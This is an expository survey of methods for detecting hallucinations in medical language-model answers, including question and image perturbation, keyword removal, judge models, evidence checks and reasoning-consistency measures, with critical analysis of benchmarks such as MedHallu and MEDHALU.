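Resampling misses a false answer that the model gives every time. Some detectors therefore alter the question or the answer and use the model's response as a sign of possible hallucination.

An answer that rests on the evidence in a question should stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect that evidence, and should change when the decisive evidence is removed. An answer that fails either test is suspect, even if nobody has looked up the correct one.

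### One case and two edits

Suppose a plumber has sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and his doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The usual test is a CT scan with contrast dye, but he once had a life-threatening reaction to it. A model correctly recommends a ventilation-perfusion scan, which doesn't need the dye. One edit to the question changes the plumber to an electrician, and another deletes the reaction, which makes the CT scan the best choice.

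| Answer after the new job | Answer after deleting the reaction | What the detector concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | The answer depends on the reaction and not on the job, so accept it |
| Same | Same | The answer may not depend on the reaction, so flag it |
| Different | Different | The model may be guessing, so flag it |
| Different | Same | An irrelevant detail matters more than the reaction, so flag it |

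A model that overlooked the reaction would recommend the CT scan all three times. A detector that tried only irrelevant edits would accept this dangerous answer because it stayed the same. Deleting the reaction would reveal the error, since the recommendation should change but doesn't.

Other wrong answers pass both tests. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that catheter angiography needs no contrast dye, and so recommends that procedure. It gives the same answer if the patient is an electrician, and switches to the CT scan when the reaction is removed from the question. The detector would accept the answer, although the procedure would expose the patient to the dye. The edits can show that the reaction influenced the answer, but not that the model drew the right conclusion from it.

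Sound answers can also fail this test, because the rest of the case may still support them after the deletion. In Xu and colleagues' study, clinicians found the original answer defensible after nearly all the edits they reviewed, so a detector that flagged every unchanged answer would raise many false alarms. Someone also has to decide which detail is decisive, and that takes much of the knowledge needed to answer the question.

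### Removing keywords in two stages

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) edit every part of the question in turn, so they do not have to choose the decisive detail. Their results also show that strong dependence on a piece of evidence is no sign that an answer is sound. On questions about scientists, blanking out a keyword shifted Llama-3.1-8B's preference between two candidate answers about as much when its original answer was wrong (0.45 on their scale) as when it was right (0.50).

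They look instead at which answer the model prefers after they delete the keyword. In their example, a model must choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The musician recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model still chooses Clapton, perhaps because its training linked him more strongly with the record label. With the label deleted, the model can use the All-Stars clue to choose Stewart. If the model had correctly chosen Stewart at first, deleting the All-Stars clue would leave it undecided, because the label fits both men.

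The detector measures this in three steps:

1. Take the model's answer and one alternative, and calculate how much more probable the model makes its own answer. The score is the difference in average log-probability per token.
2. Divide the question into two-word pieces. Blank out each piece in turn by replacing its numerical representation with an average one, and record how far the score moves.
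3. Delete the most influential piece from the text, then repeat the procedure on the remaining words.

This produces 127 numbers for each answer. Of these, 47 describe the probabilities of the two answers and how they shift over the two stages. The other 80 summarise the model's internal activations, and 64 of those come from the unedited question. Tong and colleagues used answers already marked right or wrong to train a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight, to predict whether a new answer is right. They trained it on four-fifths of each dataset and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. They kept all questions about the same scientist in the same fifth so that training on one question about a scientist couldn't help the classifier with another in the test.

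The table shows the AUROC for three small open models. In ScientistQA, the model chooses between two scientists, and the ScientistQA results cover only questions where the model had passed a separate check of its knowledge of the relevant facts. DROP contains questions about a supplied passage, and GSM8K contains multi-step school arithmetic problems.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
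|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |

With Llama, semantic entropy scored 0.518 on the same ScientistQA questions, barely above chance. Keyword removal therefore catches errors that resampling misses, although it was trained on about 1,000 labelled answers. On all the ScientistQA questions, including those where the model lacked the facts, keyword removal's score fell to 0.794.

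Tong and colleagues found more direct evidence that keywords cause some of the errors by blanking them out. They took 91 questions that Llama had got wrong, each with two keywords that favoured different answers. When they sampled new answers to the unaltered questions, 37.9% were right. Blanking out the keyword that favoured the wrong answer raised accuracy to 52.4%, while blanking out the one that favoured the right answer lowered it to 15.4%. When they blanked out unrelated words instead of the misleading keyword, accuracy was 38.0%. Because they selected questions with competing keywords, the experiment can't show how common such errors are.

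### What the weaker arithmetic result implies for diagnosis

Tong and colleagues suggest that the detector does worse on arithmetic because errors build up over many steps, so no single keyword is responsible. If they are right, the detector should work better on diagnoses where one striking detail leads the model to a familiar disease, as the parents' origins did in the sickle cell case that Ness and colleagues altered. It should be less useful for calculating a dose or weighing many weak findings.

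Their classification of the errors doesn't fit this explanation well. They attributed only 11.2% of the TriviaQA errors to distraction by something in the question, compared with 47.1% of the GSM8K errors. Yet the detector did best on TriviaQA with Llama and worst on GSM8K. They caution that these percentages aren't strictly comparable between datasets. DROP doesn't fit the explanation well either, because many of its questions require counting or subtraction.

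The length of the answers may matter more. On GSM8K, the detector scored whole written solutions, in which one wrong number may be a tiny part of the text, whereas the other tests had short answers. If so, errors would be harder to detect in a diagnosis with a page of reasoning than in the name of a disease alone, even if the medicine were the same.

Needing an alternative answer is another obstacle, because a doctor may be considering six diseases, and both the model's answer and the alternative could be wrong. When Tong and colleagues removed the alternative, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.18 on the three tests other than GSM8K. The largest drop was from 0.907 to 0.728, for Qwen on DROP.

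A hospital would also need labelled answers and access to the model's internal activations, which rules out most closed models. A classifier trained on questions about scientists worked on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.93, but those questions had the same format as the training questions, and none of the datasets was medical.

### Rewriting the answer

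Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*, describe MetaQA, a detector that works on closed models. In software testing, metamorphic relations are rules for how a change in the input should affect the output, and they let testers find faults without knowing the correct output. MetaQA applies such rules to the model's answer and leaves the question unchanged.

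The model first gives a short answer, such as "Acetazolamide prevents acute mountain sickness." It then writes several paraphrases and several negations of that sentence. In separate prompts, the same model judges whether each new sentence is true, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". A consistent model should accept the paraphrases and reject the negations. If it rejected one of five paraphrases and accepted two of five negations, three of the ten judgements would conflict with the original answer, giving a score of 0.3.

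Checking each sentence separately can catch a false answer that resampling misses. In a legal example, ChatGPT gave nearly the same false answer each time, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a hallucination score of only 0.1, while MetaQA gave it the maximum of 1.0.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral-7B on three sets of general questions. MetaQA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.154 to 0.368 higher than SelfCheckGPT's, mainly because MetaQA caught more hallucinations. With Mistral-7B, MetaQA's average F1 was still poor, at 0.435 against SelfCheckGPT's 0.205. Mistral-7B hallucinated in 51% of its answers on HotpotQA, one of the three sets, so flagging every answer there would give an F1 of about 0.68.

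This test can miss a falsehood that the model has learned thoroughly as easily as resampling can. If the model treats a health myth as true, it will accept the paraphrases and reject the negations. Patient cases are also difficult because the model judges each sentence without seeing the original question. "The patient should have a ventilation-perfusion scan" is neither true nor false unless the sentence also mentions the suspected clot and the reaction to the dye.

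### Disturbing a medical image

The medical detectors of this kind work on images, so they don't show how well the approach would perform on text-only medical questions. Models that interpret scans may answer from the wording of the question and hardly use the image, and these detectors address that specific weakness.

*Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, MICCAI 2025) presents a detector called VASE. *UniVRSE* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends it to written reports. Both versions compare the model's answers about an image with its answers about a distorted copy.

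UniVRSE samples ten answers while rotating, cropping or brightening the image slightly, and ten more after adding noise that blurs fine detail. It groups the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and calculates each meaning's share of the answers without the noise (*P*) and with it (*P*′). It then calculates 2*P* − *P*′ for each meaning, converts the results into positive shares that add up to 1, and takes their entropy. High entropy is meant to indicate a hallucination.

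The table applies this formula to four invented cases. For simplicity, it counts answers, whereas the researchers weight them by probability.

| Original image | Noisy image | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 answers say A, 1 says B | 5 say A, 5 say B | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 9 say A, 1 says B | 9 say A, 1 says B | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 10 say A | 10 say B | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 say A | 10 say A | 0 | 0 |

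When the answers to the original image vary, the formula works as intended: answers that the noise doesn't affect get a higher score, since they probably owe little to the image. When the answers are unanimous, the ranking reverses. A model that gave the same false answer 20 times regardless of the image would score 0, the least suspicious value possible, so this method also misses stable wrong answers.

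On questions about images, UniVRSE's AUROC was usually about 0.02 higher than semantic entropy's. With MedGemma 4B on RAD-VQA, a radiology test, AUROC rose from 0.719 with semantic entropy to 0.763 with UniVRSE. With the same model on chest X-ray questions from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, AUROC was 0.524 with semantic entropy and 0.520 with UniVRSE, both close to chance.

Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025) tested VASE independently in *HEDGE* and got mixed results. They used the same radiology collection, with several prompts and a similar way of grouping answers. VASE beat semantic entropy in all eight settings with MedGemma, by 0.02 to 0.08, but lost in all eight with LLaVA-Med, by up to 0.03, whereas Liao and colleagues had reported gains with that model. The tests differ somewhat, since Gautam and colleagues included yes/no questions and applied rotation and noise together.

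They also tried VASE on Qwen2.5-VL with only one answer to the original image and one to a distorted copy, and it still had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.75. With only two answers, the score is lowest when they agree, so VASE was apparently detecting hallucinations by whether the answer changed. This fits the premise that a sound answer stays the same after an irrelevant edit more closely than it fits Liao and colleagues' explanation, in which a sound answer should change when the image degrades.

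### Edits that are too weak or too strong

Whether the answer should change depends on how much relevant information the edit destroys. A slight rotation leaves a collapsed lung visible, so the answer should stay the same, but a model that never used the image would also pass this test. Heavy noise might hide the thin line that marks the edge of the lung, in which case the model would be right to change its answer.

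Liao and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off with MedGemma on RAD-VQA. Slight edits alone raised the AUROC only from 0.7187 to 0.7194. Comparing the answers with those for a noisy image raised it to 0.744, and doing both raised it to 0.763. The second strongest of four noise levels worked best. They chose that level using the same 200 questions that gave their largest gain in question answering, so tuning may explain part of that gain.

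In their response to the conference paper's reviewers, they argued that the blur used in earlier work can obscure the fine details needed to diagnose a collapsed lung, but they did not show that stronger edits remove what a radiologist needs. One reviewer remained unconvinced because neither model predictions nor a study with human readers supported the claim. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong an edit can be before it removes necessary detail, and that limit probably differs between a large tumour and a hairline fracture.

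Changes to a question's text can also be too small or too large. Replacing "fever" with "pyrexia" may not reveal anything, while deleting the fever may change the correct diagnosis.

In *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, Song, Qin and colleagues (2026) avoid the trade-off by altering the description instead of the image. If a model reports a finding in the left kidney, they create a description that can't refer to the same place, such as one naming the right kidney. A separate small model, trained to locate structures in medical images, draws a box for each description and gives its confidence. The suspicion score is 1 − (*s* − *o* × *c*), where *s* is the confidence for the original description, *c* the confidence for the altered one, and *o* the overlap between the boxes.

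In one example, the small model located a brain tumour with confidence 0.839 and found nothing for "a normal brain", so the score was 0.161. In another, it located "a normal right kidney" with confidence 0.536 but "thoracic cavity" with confidence 0.954 in a partly overlapping box. The score rose to 0.815, correctly indicating a hallucination.

The detector caught 92–97% of the hallucinations in descriptions of MRI scans, with a precision of 90–94%. On CT scans it caught 60–63%, with a precision of 60–68%. About half of the descriptions in the test were hallucinated, so flagging all of them would have given a precision of about 50%. Song and colleagues state that their method had the highest precision on both types of scan, but on CT a competing method had higher precision for two of the four models.

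Even the MRI results may not carry over to ordinary use. The researchers induced the hallucinations with labels that excluded the true finding, and the detector builds its altered descriptions in a similar way. A model's spontaneous mistakes, such as misjudging the size of a real tumour, may not contradict the image as clearly.

### The number of model calls

These detectors differ greatly in how much computation they need beyond generating the answer being checked. The figures below are derived from each procedure and assume a 100-word question where length affects the amount of computation.

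| Detector | Additional model calls |
|---|---|
| One irrelevant edit and one deletion | 2 answers |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | 10 answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| MetaQA with five paraphrases and five negations | 2 lists of sentences and 10 short judgements |
| UniVRSE | 20 answers, plus comparisons of meaning |
| Two-stage keyword removal | About 200 scoring passes |

A scoring pass takes less computation than generating an answer because the model only calculates the probability of existing text. Tong and colleagues also cut the number of edits by roughly a third to a half by first estimating which words mattered, with little loss of AUROC on most tests. UniVRSE requires a lot of computation for written reports because it checks each claim separately. A report with 15 claims would need 300 sampled answers.

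UniVRSE outperforms semantic entropy partly because it uses 20 answers rather than ten. Gautam and colleagues found that using more than 10 to 15 answers of each kind added at most 0.01 to 0.02 to the AUROC. Extra answers would therefore probably not close the widest gaps between the two methods, but they could account for many of the smaller ones.

The two-edit check appears to take the least work because the table leaves out the work of choosing the edits. If the model's answers vary at random, each version of the question also needs several answers, and generating ten for each of the three versions would take more work than UniVRSE.

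## Detection by judge models, evidence checks and the reasoning text

The detectors described so far mostly compare a model's answer with other output from the same model, so they can miss a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly. Other detectors use a second model's assessment, published medical evidence, or the reasoning the first model wrote before its answer.

A judge model takes a question and an answer and assesses whether the answer is sound. It needs only text, so it works on answers from closed models, and it usually needs only one pass per answer. Its main weakness is that it may have learned the same falsehood as the model it judges.

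### How MedHallu tests judge models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, built a test of 10,000 medical questions, each with a true answer and a hallucinated one. The questions come from PubMedQA. Experts had labelled 1,000 of them, and the other 9,000 came from a set that a program had made by turning the titles of papers into questions. The true answers are based on the papers' own conclusions. Language models did nearly all the remaining work, in four steps:

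1. Qwen2.5-14B reads the question, the true answer and the paper's abstract. It then writes a false answer that resembles the true one and differs from it in length by no more than 10%.
2. Three other models, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, read the question and both answers without the abstract, and each picks the answer that seems more accurate. The false answer is "hard" if it fools all three models, "medium" if it fools two and "easy" if it fools one.
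3. Another model estimates how strongly each answer entails the other. The false answer passes if the lower of the two estimates is below 0.75, which is meant to exclude answers that only paraphrase the truth.
4. If the false answer fails either check, the generator tries again with automatic feedback. If every attempt fails, the procedure takes the candidate most similar to the true answer and labels it easy.

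The last step could put correct answers into the hallucinated set. A candidate can fail because it means the same as the true answer, and choosing the candidate closest to that answer makes selecting such a candidate more likely.

Some of the test's categories also include answers that would not usually be called hallucinations. About 76% of the false answers belong to a category called misinterpretation of the question. The paper's example is a question about whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, answered with a description of what vitamin C does in the body. The example for another category, incomplete information, is "Penicillin kills bacteria." Both answers are inadequate, but neither contains a false statement. The generator was instructed to write incorrect answers, so many of the actual items are probably false. But a judge that accepted a true but incomplete answer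 would be marked wrong, even though it had not missed a hallucination in the usual sense.

This may be why a small Qwen judge did worst on incomplete answers, classifying 54% of them correctly. It did best on fabricated evidence, at 76.6%, but that category makes up only 0.5% of the test, or about 50 answers.

### Results on hard cases

Each judge labeled individual answers as hallucinated or not. The table shows F1 scores for eight of the 14 judges. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

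| Judge | All answers | Hard answers | All answers, with abstract | Hard answers, with abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.619 | 0.483 | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| UltraMedical 8B (medical) | 0.619 | 0.524 | 0.773 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.607 | 0.446 | 0.841 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.606 | 0.556 | 0.676 | 0.661 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.522 | 0.372 | 0.797 | 0.722 |
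| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.424 | 0.423 |
| Med42-8B (medical) | 0.416 | 0.264 | 0.797 | 0.707 |

The weakest judges had a precision of about 0.5, which suggests that about half of the answers were hallucinated. If so, a judge that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.667. That is higher than GPT-4o's score on hard answers, and higher than every other judge's score on all answers without the abstract. GPT-4o was still the better judge, because a judge that flags every answer cannot separate hallucinated answers from sound ones. F1 misses this difference because it does not count the sound answers a judge correctly accepts.

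Qwen2.5-3B had a higher F1 than several larger models because it flagged so many answers, catching about 78% of the hallucinated ones. Its precision was 0.495, so its flags were no better than chance. This undermines Pandit and colleagues' argument that size doesn't determine detection ability, which relies on that model's score. Med42-8B, by contrast, had a precision of 0.829 but caught only about 28% of the hallucinations.

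The "hard" label also depends on which cases GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B failed. The same three models were then tested on those cases, so their low scores are partly a result of how the cases were chosen. This doesn't explain all the low scores, since Llama-3.1-8B wasn't one of the three and still scored only 0.372.

The paper reports that hard hallucinations are closer in meaning to the true answer, but the measured difference is small. On a common measure of similarity, groups of false answers that fooled the models averaged 0.715, and the others averaged 0.696.

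### Reference knowledge and the "not sure" option

Giving judges the abstract raised GPT-4o's F1 on hard answers from 0.625 to 0.811, and raised most other scores by more. OpenBioLLM-8B got worse, although the paper states that every model benefited.

Many PubMedQA questions are about the results of a single study, such as "Do youth walking and biking rates vary by environments around 5 Louisiana schools?" This helps to explain the gain, because a judge without access to the paper can do little more than guess which answer is likely. A physician who reviewed PubMedQA samples for *Medmarks* considered that question clinically irrelevant and found others so malformed that they weren't questions. Low scores without the abstract are therefore weak evidence that a judge would fail on ordinary medical advice.

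Pandit and colleagues also let the judges answer "not sure". When the judges worked without the abstract, this option raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.737 to 0.795, but GPT-4o gave a verdict on only 33.9% of the answers. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 0.619 to 0.762 and gave a verdict on 27.9%. Someone else would have to check the remaining two-thirds or more. Using these judges could still save a hospital some work if their verdicts were reliable enough to act on.

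Two of the medical models almost never used the option to abstain. OpenBioLLM-8B gave a verdict on 99.7% of the answers and BioMistral-7B on 99.2%, although neither was much better than chance. UltraMedical 8B abstained more often, giving a verdict on 69.7%.

When the judges had the abstract, they gave verdicts much more often, and the option helped less. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 95.2% of the answers, but its F1 fell from 0.877 to 0.849. The paper concludes that the option generally improved precision in this setting, but precision rose for only seven of the 13 models.

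Adding the option to abstain can also change a model's verdicts. Without the abstract, GPT-4o mini still judged 98.4% of the answers, but its precision fell from 0.772 to 0.668 while its F1 rose. It abstained too rarely to cause such a large shift, so the new wording must have made it flag more answers.

### Newer models and the choice of a judge

At least one version of the test is probably too easy for newer models. AIMS's *MedHELM MedHallu*, a Stanford page of results for 13 models on 2,000 items, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum for it to separate them. Their scores would be less impressive if they had been given the abstract, because GPT-4o already did well with it.

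*Medmarks* gave MedHallu to 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as one of 19 tests with automatically checkable answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the best combined result, but this also includes exam questions, medical coding and calculations, so it doesn't show which model is the best judge.

To choose judges for their own open-ended tests, researchers on the same project had about ten candidate judges score identical answers. People then compared the verdicts on the questions where the judges disagreed most, without knowing which judge had given which verdict. GPT-5 mini performed best overall. Gemini 3 Flash was far too lenient when giving numerical scores, so the researchers used it only for other kinds of verdict.

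This procedure can find a judge that is often wrong when others are right, but it can't find errors that all the judges share, because the reviewers concentrated on disagreements. MedHallu suggests that shared errors are a real concern. The hard group is the largest of its three difficulty groups, so more than a third of its false answers fooled three models from different companies. The share would be lower among ordinary hallucinations, because MedHallu's false answers were selected to be deceptive, but adding a second judge doesn't guarantee an independent check.

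A good judge model can also be right when it disagrees with the answer key. *Medmarks* reports that some new models knew enough to correct poor reference answers. This is useful to patients, but it makes the scores harder to interpret.

### Experts, laypeople and early models

*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier test with a confusingly similar name, compared models with people. It used 2,077 health questions from three collections. HealthQA contains short questions based on articles from a health website, LiveQA contains longer questions from the public, and MedicationQA is mostly about drugs. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers and was instructed to include a hallucination in about three-quarters of them.

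Thirty people with degrees in health or medicine and 30 without such training judged a sample of 500 answers. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones, so a judge can't score well by flagging every answer as hallucinated.

| Judge | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
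| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

GPT-4 labelled about 55–57% of the answers correctly, whereas labelling every answer as hallucinated would have been correct about 74% of the time. GPT-3.5 had written these falsehoods on request but failed to recognise many of them, which is a reason to be cautious about self-critique, where a model judges its own answers.

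The comparison between experts and models wasn't entirely fair. The experts consulted medical websites such as UpToDate and the British National Health Service site, while the models had only the question and the answer being checked. The models' instructions were also faulty, because they defined one type of hallucination as a deviation from the correct answer but didn't supply that answer.

The human results also have a problem. Agarwal and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between the experts and the intended labels (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but in the detection results the experts were right on only 59% to 81% of the answers, depending on the collection. These figures are inconsistent if they describe the same judgements.

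Giving GPT-4 an expert's explanation for each verdict raised its macro-F1 by 5 to 7 points. On HealthQA it reached 0.64, compared with 0.79 for the experts. GPT-4 therefore made poor use of the explanations, even though they could point directly to the verdict. The method also requires an expert to have already judged the answer, which leaves little reason to use a model.

On HealthQA, GPT-4 was better at detecting answers that contradicted themselves (macro-F1 of 0.72) than answers that contradicted known facts (0.65) or didn't fit the question (0.61). A self-contradiction can be found from the text alone, but recognising a false fact requires medical knowledge. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the order of difficulty is more informative than the scores.

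### Checking each claim against a source

A detector that checks claims against medical sources can catch a false claim that the answering model makes and the judge model rates as true. It usually works in three steps. Suppose a model writes, "Acetazolamide helps prevent acute mountain sickness. It is usually started the day before ascent. It is also the best treatment for fluid on the lungs at high altitude."

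1. The detector splits the answer into claims that can stand alone, replacing "it" with "acetazolamide".
2. It searches a collection of guidelines or papers for passages relevant to each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or don't address it.

The first two claims should pass. The third should fail, because guidelines recommend descent and oxygen for this condition.

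Any of the three steps can go wrong. Splitting can remove a condition, so that "safe unless the patient is pregnant" becomes "safe". The search can miss the right passage or return an outdated one. The last step can reject a sound inference because no passage states it explicitly, or accept a claim because a passage contains similar words about a different patient.

About half of the claims rejected by the pipeline that checks claims against European cardiology guidelines were sound. That figure alone doesn't show whether the search or the support test caused these errors.

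MedHallu helps separate errors in finding evidence from errors in comparing an answer with it. When Pandit and colleagues supplied the abstract, the judge had the right source, so a failed search could not explain any errors. Assuming half the answers were hallucinated, GPT-4o still missed about 13% of those and wrongly flagged about 12% of the sound ones. Faulty labels could account for some of these errors, but the rest came from comparing the answer with the evidence. A system that had to find the abstract itself would probably do worse, because it would also make search errors.

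When a judge model checks whether claims are supported, its instructions matter as much as the choice of model. In Augnito's study of clinical notes, giving the judge clinical criteria and reference material greatly reduced the measured hallucination rate. A stricter test catches more unsupported claims but also rejects more reasonable inferences.

Evidence checks work particularly well for invented details. A search for the fictional drug Neurostatin should find no source that describes it, and the detector can treat this as a warning even if every language model responds as if the drug were real. But missing evidence doesn't prove that a drug is invented, because a real drug may be too new to appear in the collection being searched.

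Evidence checks are much worse at catching errors caused by misleading context. In the sickle cell case that Ness and colleagues altered, a model could correctly state that haemoglobin C is inherited and more common in some regions, and sources would support both claims. The error is giving these facts more weight than the blood smear, which checking claims one at a time doesn't detect.

Whether a detector catches an error also depends on the source it checks the answer against. Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about chronic mountain sickness with reasoning about the acute disease. Its claim that acetazolamide prevents the acute disease was true, so a guideline would support it. To catch the error, the detector would also have to compare the answer with the question.

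### Checking the reasoning for consistency

Reasoning models give a detector more text to examine. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) introduces RACE, which samples several responses to a question and reduces each chain of thought to its essential steps. It then combines four checks:

- whether the chains agree with one another across samples;
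- how widely the final answers spread, measured by entropy;
- whether each chain supports the answer that follows it;
- whether the steps within a chain fit together.

Checking whether the model's answer matches its reasoning is the most useful addition to semantic entropy. In the organophosphate case from the MedGemma study, the model identified atropine as the antidote in its reasoning but chose neostigmine as its answer. If it did this every time, semantic entropy would be zero because the answers would all agree, but the check would still detect the mismatch.

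RACE is a general-purpose method, not a medical one. It needs the reasoning text, which some companies hide or replace with a summary, so it can't be used on many commercial reasoning models.

A more basic limitation is that consistent reasoning can rest on a false premise. If every chain treats Neurostatin as a real drug, contains sensible reasoning about its dose and ends with that dose, all four checks will pass. A chain that looks sound may also not have produced the answer, because in the experiments that edited chains, answers often changed without any sign of the reason in the text.

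### Measuring reasoning inside the model

*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) avoids relying only on the written words. A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state of an intermediate layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. The paper's reasoning score measures how much these predictions still change in the late layers. For one step of the chain, it is the average of

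JSD(*p*<sub>final</sub>, *p*<sub>*j*</sub>)

over the tokens in the step and a chosen set of late layers *j*. Here *p*<sub>final</sub> is the final layer's distribution over possible next tokens, and *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is the provisional distribution at layer *j*. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have nothing in common.

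If only two tokens are possible and a late layer and the final layer both give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0. If the late layer gives 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the divergence is 0.37. The paper interprets low scores as shallow pattern matching and higher ones as deeper reasoning. It associates hallucination with scores that fluctuate early in the chain and with later steps that return to a flawed earlier step. So its detector uses the pattern over the whole chain instead of a single cut-off.

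This approach requires access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. It is also unclear how to interpret the score in medicine. Naming the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness requires little more than recall, so a model that reaches the right answer in an early layer hasn't made a mistake. A model could also use a lot of internal computation to justify a wrong hint. The score might be more informative on questions where the familiar answer is wrong, such as those in mARC-QA, because recall alone should fail on them.

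*HalluGuard* (2026) starts from the causes of hallucination. It sets an upper limit on the total risk by adding a data-driven part, which comes from mismatches in training, and a reasoning-driven part, which comes from instability while the model generates its answer. A simplified version of the idea treats answers as points in space. Let *u*\* be the correct answer, *u* the answer the model gave and *ū* the average of the answers it might have given. Then

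‖*u*\* − *u*‖ ≤ ‖*u*\* − *ū*‖ + ‖*ū* − *u*‖.

The first term on the right is the distance between the truth and the model's typical answer, and the second is the distance between that typical answer and the one it gave. If a model repeats the same health myth every time, the first term is large and the second is zero. A model that usually gives the right dose but makes a calculation error one time in ten has a small first term, and its second term is large when the error occurs.

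Resampling can measure only the second term, because that term doesn't involve the correct answer. To estimate both kinds of risk without knowing the correct answer, *HalluGuard* uses the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how small changes to a model's parameters would affect its outputs. This again requires access to the model's internals, and the measure is indirect. The parameters don't label myths and facts, so the method depends on myths and facts leaving different traces in the model. Good results on general benchmarks don't establish that this holds for medical falsehoods.

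### Failures that each method could catch

The table shows how the three approaches would apply to failures from the experiments with altered questions. The entries are inferred from how the methods work, not from a direct test.

| Failure | Judge model | Evidence check | Consistency of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accepts an invented drug | Only if the judge doubts the drug | Likely, because no source describes it | Unlikely if every chain accepts it |
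| The chain misreads an edited question | Possible if the judge sees the chain | Only if the question is one of the sources | Unlikely if every chain misreads it |
| The chain supports one option and the model chooses another | Possible if the judge sees the chain | Unlikely if the claims in the chain are true | Likely |
| The model argues for a wrong option because of a hint | Possible if the judge doesn't see the hint | Only if the argument contains a false claim | Unlikely if the argument is coherent |

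When a question contains a wrong hint, a developer could improve the judge's chances of detecting a hallucination by removing the hint before the judge reads the question. This is easy in an experiment, where the researchers know which line they added. In a real conversation, the misleading line might be a relative's opinion or an old diagnosis, and the developer would first have to know that it was wrong.

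## How far the published detection results can be trusted

Many benchmarks for hallucination detectors contain about as many false answers as true ones, and in many of them a language model was instructed to write the false answers. In a hospital, false answers would probably be rarer, and they would be unintentional. A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark and much worse in a clinic. Its score is also unreliable if the benchmark's labels are wrong.

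### Sound inferences labelled as hallucinations

*Beyond Literal Summarization*, an Augnito Research study of clinical notes, shows how much measured hallucination rates depend on the labels. On notes from 100 consultations, it reports an average rate of 35.2% from a strictly literal judge and 10.4% from human annotators. If the annotators were right, roughly 70% of the literal judge's flags were mistakes. For example, it flagged "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting". A detector tested against the literal judge's labels would be marked wrong for accepting accurate sentences like these.

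The judge with clinical criteria found a rate of 9.1%, close to the annotators' figure, but the judge and the annotators may have flagged different claims. The paper doesn't report how well they agreed, or how well the annotators agreed with one another, and it names only one doctor who checked the notes.

The second judge may also be too lenient. It accepted a plan to consider referring the patient to a specialist because guidelines recommend this if symptoms persist, but the doctor never suggested it, so the note misrepresents the consultation. The paper gives two examples of fabrications that this judge caught, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, but neither appears in the sample note printed with them. That note does record a "15 pack-year" smoking history, which the paper doesn't discuss. The patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years,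 and pack-years also depend on how many cigarettes he smoked a day.

Agreement between language models does not show that clinicians would agree with them. *MedHal-Loc* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether detectors can find the false part of an answer. Three models marked the false passage in each of 40 hallucinated answers from MedHallu. Their markings overlapped closely (0.87 out of 1), but a human expert who checked 18 of the passages fully accepted only one. Most of the answers reversed a study's whole conclusion, so no single phrase was the error. Kim, Jeong and colleagues' annotators, who had medical training, also often disagreed with each other about the type of hallucination.

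### Errors written to order and spontaneous errors

Researchers produce errors deliberately because spontaneous ones are unpredictable and expensive to label. The 40 MedHallu answers that Chen and colleagues call "natural" were also written by a model on request, so they can't show how spontaneous errors differ from deliberate ones.

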